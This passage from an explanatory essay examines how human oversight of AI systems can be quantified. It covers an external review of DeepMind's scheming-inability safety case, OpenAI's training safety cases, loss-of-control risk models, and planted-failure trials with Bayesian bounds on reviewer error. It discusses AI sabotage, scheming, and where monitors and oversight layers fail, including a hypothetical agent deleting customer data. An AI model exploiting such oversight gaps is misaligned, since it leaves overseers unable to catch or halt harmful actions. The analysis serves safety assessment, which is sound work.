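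DeepMind bases the stealth requirement on the assumption that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. It reasons that a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill to do the same.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. DeepMind had labelled its evidence for the assumption "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees.

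Two accidents show that one accepted change can do severe harm under ordinary controls, without any stealth. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These accidents don't show how often such harm happens.

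The reviewers then built counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case has not justified its conclusion. In their counter-case on human oversight, they concluded that oversight was "assumed, not evidenced". They first objected to the lack of detail about who oversees what. They then disputed the comparison with employees, since AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale, repeat the same error in many places, and produce more than people can review. The people overseeing them are also prone to fatigue and misplaced trust. DeepMind had itself listed several of these weaknesses.

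Inserting an HEP of 0.07 would not have repaired the case. Without a description of the oversight, an analyst has no failure event to assign the number to. DeepMind also hadn't defined severe harm, so there was no target to compare the result with. The reviewers had to use their own definition, such as losses above $1 billion in a single incident. They suggested that DeepMind collect evidence of how oversight reviewers and monitors perform against an adversary in realistic conditions, and show that the layers of oversight fail independently.

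The reviewers gave no numerical confidence either. They decided that numbers for DeepMind's tests would be highly subjective and that the tests overlapped. The main dispute was also about whether the tests measured the right abilities, which no way of combining the results could settle. The reviewers didn't estimate confidence in the whole case because its logic still had gaps. That seems right, since a percentage would have hidden the more useful finding that a premise lacked evidence.

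The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to make a deployment decision or had written it as research. They judged it by the stricter standard required for a deployment decision.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

OpenAI has proposed using safety cases earlier, while it trains its models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that the company published on 29 September 2026 for reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines do not cover deployment. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi thought the measures might not be enough, but that fully implementing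 them would be far better than current practice.

One proposed safeguard is an alert that reaches an on-call person and also pauses the training run automatically. If the pause doesn't wait for the person, a slow response delays training but doesn't let the run continue. The dangerous error is then restarting a run that should stay paused, and an HEP for responding to alarms wouldn't measure how often people do that.

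By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as one of its new processes, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also described several layers of protection, meant to reduce its reliance on any single safeguard. As with two reviewers, the layers help less if they can fail for the same reason.

### Risks that are ready for numbers

Carlucci and colleagues considered a quantitative model of loss of control and decided against it. They define loss of control inside an AI company as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. To calculate its probability, an analyst would divide the path to harm into steps, estimate the probability of each step and combine the estimates. Researchers have done this for cyberattacks, where they have a standard list of attack steps and decades of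 data.

Carlucci and colleagues found every stage of this process lacking for loss of control. Analysts have no established way to divide the path into steps, no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate, and no mature tests of how inclined a model is to misbehave. Fault trees and event trees are also weak here because they trace accidents to failures of separate parts. For example, an alert that takes thirty minutes to reach a person may work as designed and still be too slow for an agent that acts in seconds.

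Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, are more optimistic. They write the expected loss from a decision as

$$\text{expected loss} = P(F) \times P(H \mid F, A) \times E[S \mid H]$$

Here $P(F)$ is the probability that the AI system fails, and $P(H \mid F, A)$ is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level $A$. The last term is the average loss when harm occurs. If every faulty output that takes effect does harm, $P(H \mid F, A)$ is the probability that nobody stops a faulty output. If a human reviewer is also the only safeguard, this probability is the reviewer's HEP.

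In one example, a lender makes 1,000 credit decisions a month using an AI system that fails in 3% of them. Each failure that takes effect costs $50,000. With almost full automation, 85% of failures take effect and cost $1,275,000 a month, compared with 15% and $225,000 with human review. Review therefore saves $1,050,000, far more than its assumed cost of $100,000.

The 15% miss rate is an assumption, not a measurement or a value taken from HRA. The decision about whether to pay for review hardly depends on it, because review would still pay for itself if reviewers missed as many as 78% of the failures. A promise of no more than five harmful decisions a month depends on it much more, because a miss rate of 40% would give twelve.

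Srivastava and Sah also apply the formula to Knight Capital's loss of $440 million and infer that the software release had a 98% chance of failing. This doesn't follow, because they treat the loss that occurred as the average loss, and a release with a 1% chance of failing could have produced the same loss. They leave empirical validation of the framework to future work.

The formula is sound under its assumptions, but the probabilities it uses have to be estimated separately. The server company can estimate them because it expects dozens of harmful proposals a year and can count how many get through. Nobody has a comparable record for a catastrophic loss of control, so Carlucci and colleagues' caution is justified in that case.

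### Working backwards from the limit

The company could avoid estimating the HEP by setting it to 1, as Frazer-Nash suggested, but its claim would then fail. Even an HEP of 1 may not be the worst case for the whole system. Programmers might maintain the test less carefully because they know an engineer also reviews every change. The engineer might also reject an urgent security fix, which is a different error with its own consequences.

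A less drastic approach is to find the break-even value, the highest HEP at which the company still meets its limit:

$$\text{break-even HEP} = \frac{\text{limit}}{\text{harmful proposals a year} \times \text{share of the engineer's misses that the test also misses}}$$

The last column of the table shows how many planted harmful changes the engineer would have to catch, without missing any, for the company to be 95% confident that the HEP is below the break-even value.

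| Harmful proposals a year | Engineer's misses that the test also misses | Break-even HEP | Planted changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 0.25 | 11 |
| 74 | 10% | 0.14 | 21 |
| 40 | 50% | 0.05 | 59 |
| 40 | All of them, or no test | 0.025 | 119 |

The company's 0.07 still holds if harmful proposals nearly double, but not if the test misses half of what the engineer misses. The company should therefore measure how many of the engineer's misses the test also misses before refining the HEP further.

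Break-even analysis doesn't show whether the engineer's error probability is above or below the break-even value of 0.25. All four methods gave values below 0.25, but most groups of volunteers in the approval experiments had higher error rates than that. An analyst who calls 0.25 "unreasonably high" for a professional engineer still needs evidence for that judgement.

### Trials with planted failures

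If an engineer catches all of $n$ planted harmful changes, the 95% upper bound on the HEP is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This gives the earlier figures of about 300 changes for a bound of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. As Zhao and colleagues explain, 95% confidence here means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It doesn't mean the HEP has a 95% probability of being below the bound.

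A good engineer can easily fail a short trial. An engineer with a true HEP of 0.07, far below the break-even value of 0.25, has only a 45% chance of catching all 11 planted changes. If the company plants 18 changes and allows one miss, it gets the same confidence and the engineer passes 64% of the time. The company has to choose the rule before the trial. An engineer whose true HEP is 0.25 has about a 4% chance of passing the 11-change trial once, but a 19% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

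The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 changes are 30 faults in ten versions each, and the engineer either catches or misses all ten versions of a fault. The 300 changes then give only 30 independent results, and the bound is about 9.5% instead of 1%.

Planting harmful changes can also make the trial unrepresentative. The company sees about 40 harmful changes among 40,000 proposals a year. Adding 3,000 more in one year would make them about seventy times as common, and engineers may well catch a larger share of faults when faults are common. Planting only 40 a year would still double the natural rate. At that pace, the company would need about three months to plant 11 changes, three years for 119 and 75 years for 3,000. It would probably switch to a new agent long before the longer trials ended.

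Trials alone cannot realistically provide enough evidence for the most severe harms. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues note that systems capable of severe harm must typically be shown to have a failure probability of around one in a billion. Under the same formula, that would require about three billion planted changes.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A company may have good reasons, before any trial, to think that its engineer performs well. To include these reasons in ordinary Bayesian updating, the analyst needs to specify a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the HEP is at most 0.01", and finds the least favourable prior consistent with it.

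Let $\varepsilon$ be the goal, $\theta$ the prior confidence that the HEP meets it, and $b$ the bound the company wants to claim, where $b$ is higher than $\varepsilon$. After $n$ changes with no misses, Zhao and colleagues prove that the confidence in the bound is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

Under the least favourable prior, the HEP can take only two values. With probability $\theta$ the engineer only just meets the goal, and otherwise the HEP is just above the bound, where the excess is hardest to detect.

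Suppose the company takes no credit for the test, so it needs an HEP of at most 0.025, and its goal is 0.01. To reach 95% confidence with no misses, it needs the following numbers of planted changes.

| Prior confidence that the HEP is at most 0.01 | Planted changes needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 49 |
| 50% | 193 |
| 10% | 337 |

The ordinary trial needed 119, so conservative inference can require fewer or more. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. A standard analysis required 275 million miles without a fatality to claim that the cars were as safe as human drivers. Conservative inference required 69 million miles given 90% prior confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million given 10%.

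The company needs evidence for its prior confidence, and the combined HEP provides very little. With the same correlated errors as before, the four methods imply only about a 4% chance that the HEP is at most 0.01. With a prior confidence of 4%, the company would need about 400 planted changes. It can't quote 0.07 as its best estimate and then claim 90% confidence that the HEP is at most 0.01.

If the company starts with 90% confidence in its goal and considers 0.0001 the lowest credible HEP, a single miss raises the number of changes required from 49 to 250. After a miss, the least favourable prior puts the whole 90% on 0.0001. A miss is very unlikely at that value, so observing one is strong evidence against it. No number of successful trials could support a bound below 0.01, because the company stated no belief about lower values except that minimum.

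A result is conservative only for the quantity the analyst chose. The least favourable prior for an upper bound on the HEP differs from the one for its expected value, and Zhao and colleagues show that swapping them gives optimistic results. The company therefore has to decide before the calculation whether its target is a bound or an average. The method also assumes independent trials, so it doesn't solve the problem of repeated faults.

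Zhao and colleagues extend the method to systems that change by asking how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and then gets an update. If the developer is 99% confident that the update did no harm, it needs another 19 million miles. If it is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because it had strong prior confidence in the old version's safety but has only a weaker belief that the new one is no worse. The server company would face the same problem each time it replaced its agent, even if the engineer stayed the same.

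For a self-driving car, strong prior confidence might come from a simple safety system that engineers can verify separately, such as one that stops the car. Nobody can verify a person's judgement this way. But the server company could add a fixed rule that blocks the agent from deleting customer data, and its programmers could check that rule thoroughly. High prior confidence in the rule would then be reasonable, and the engineer's HEP would no longer have to cover those deletions.
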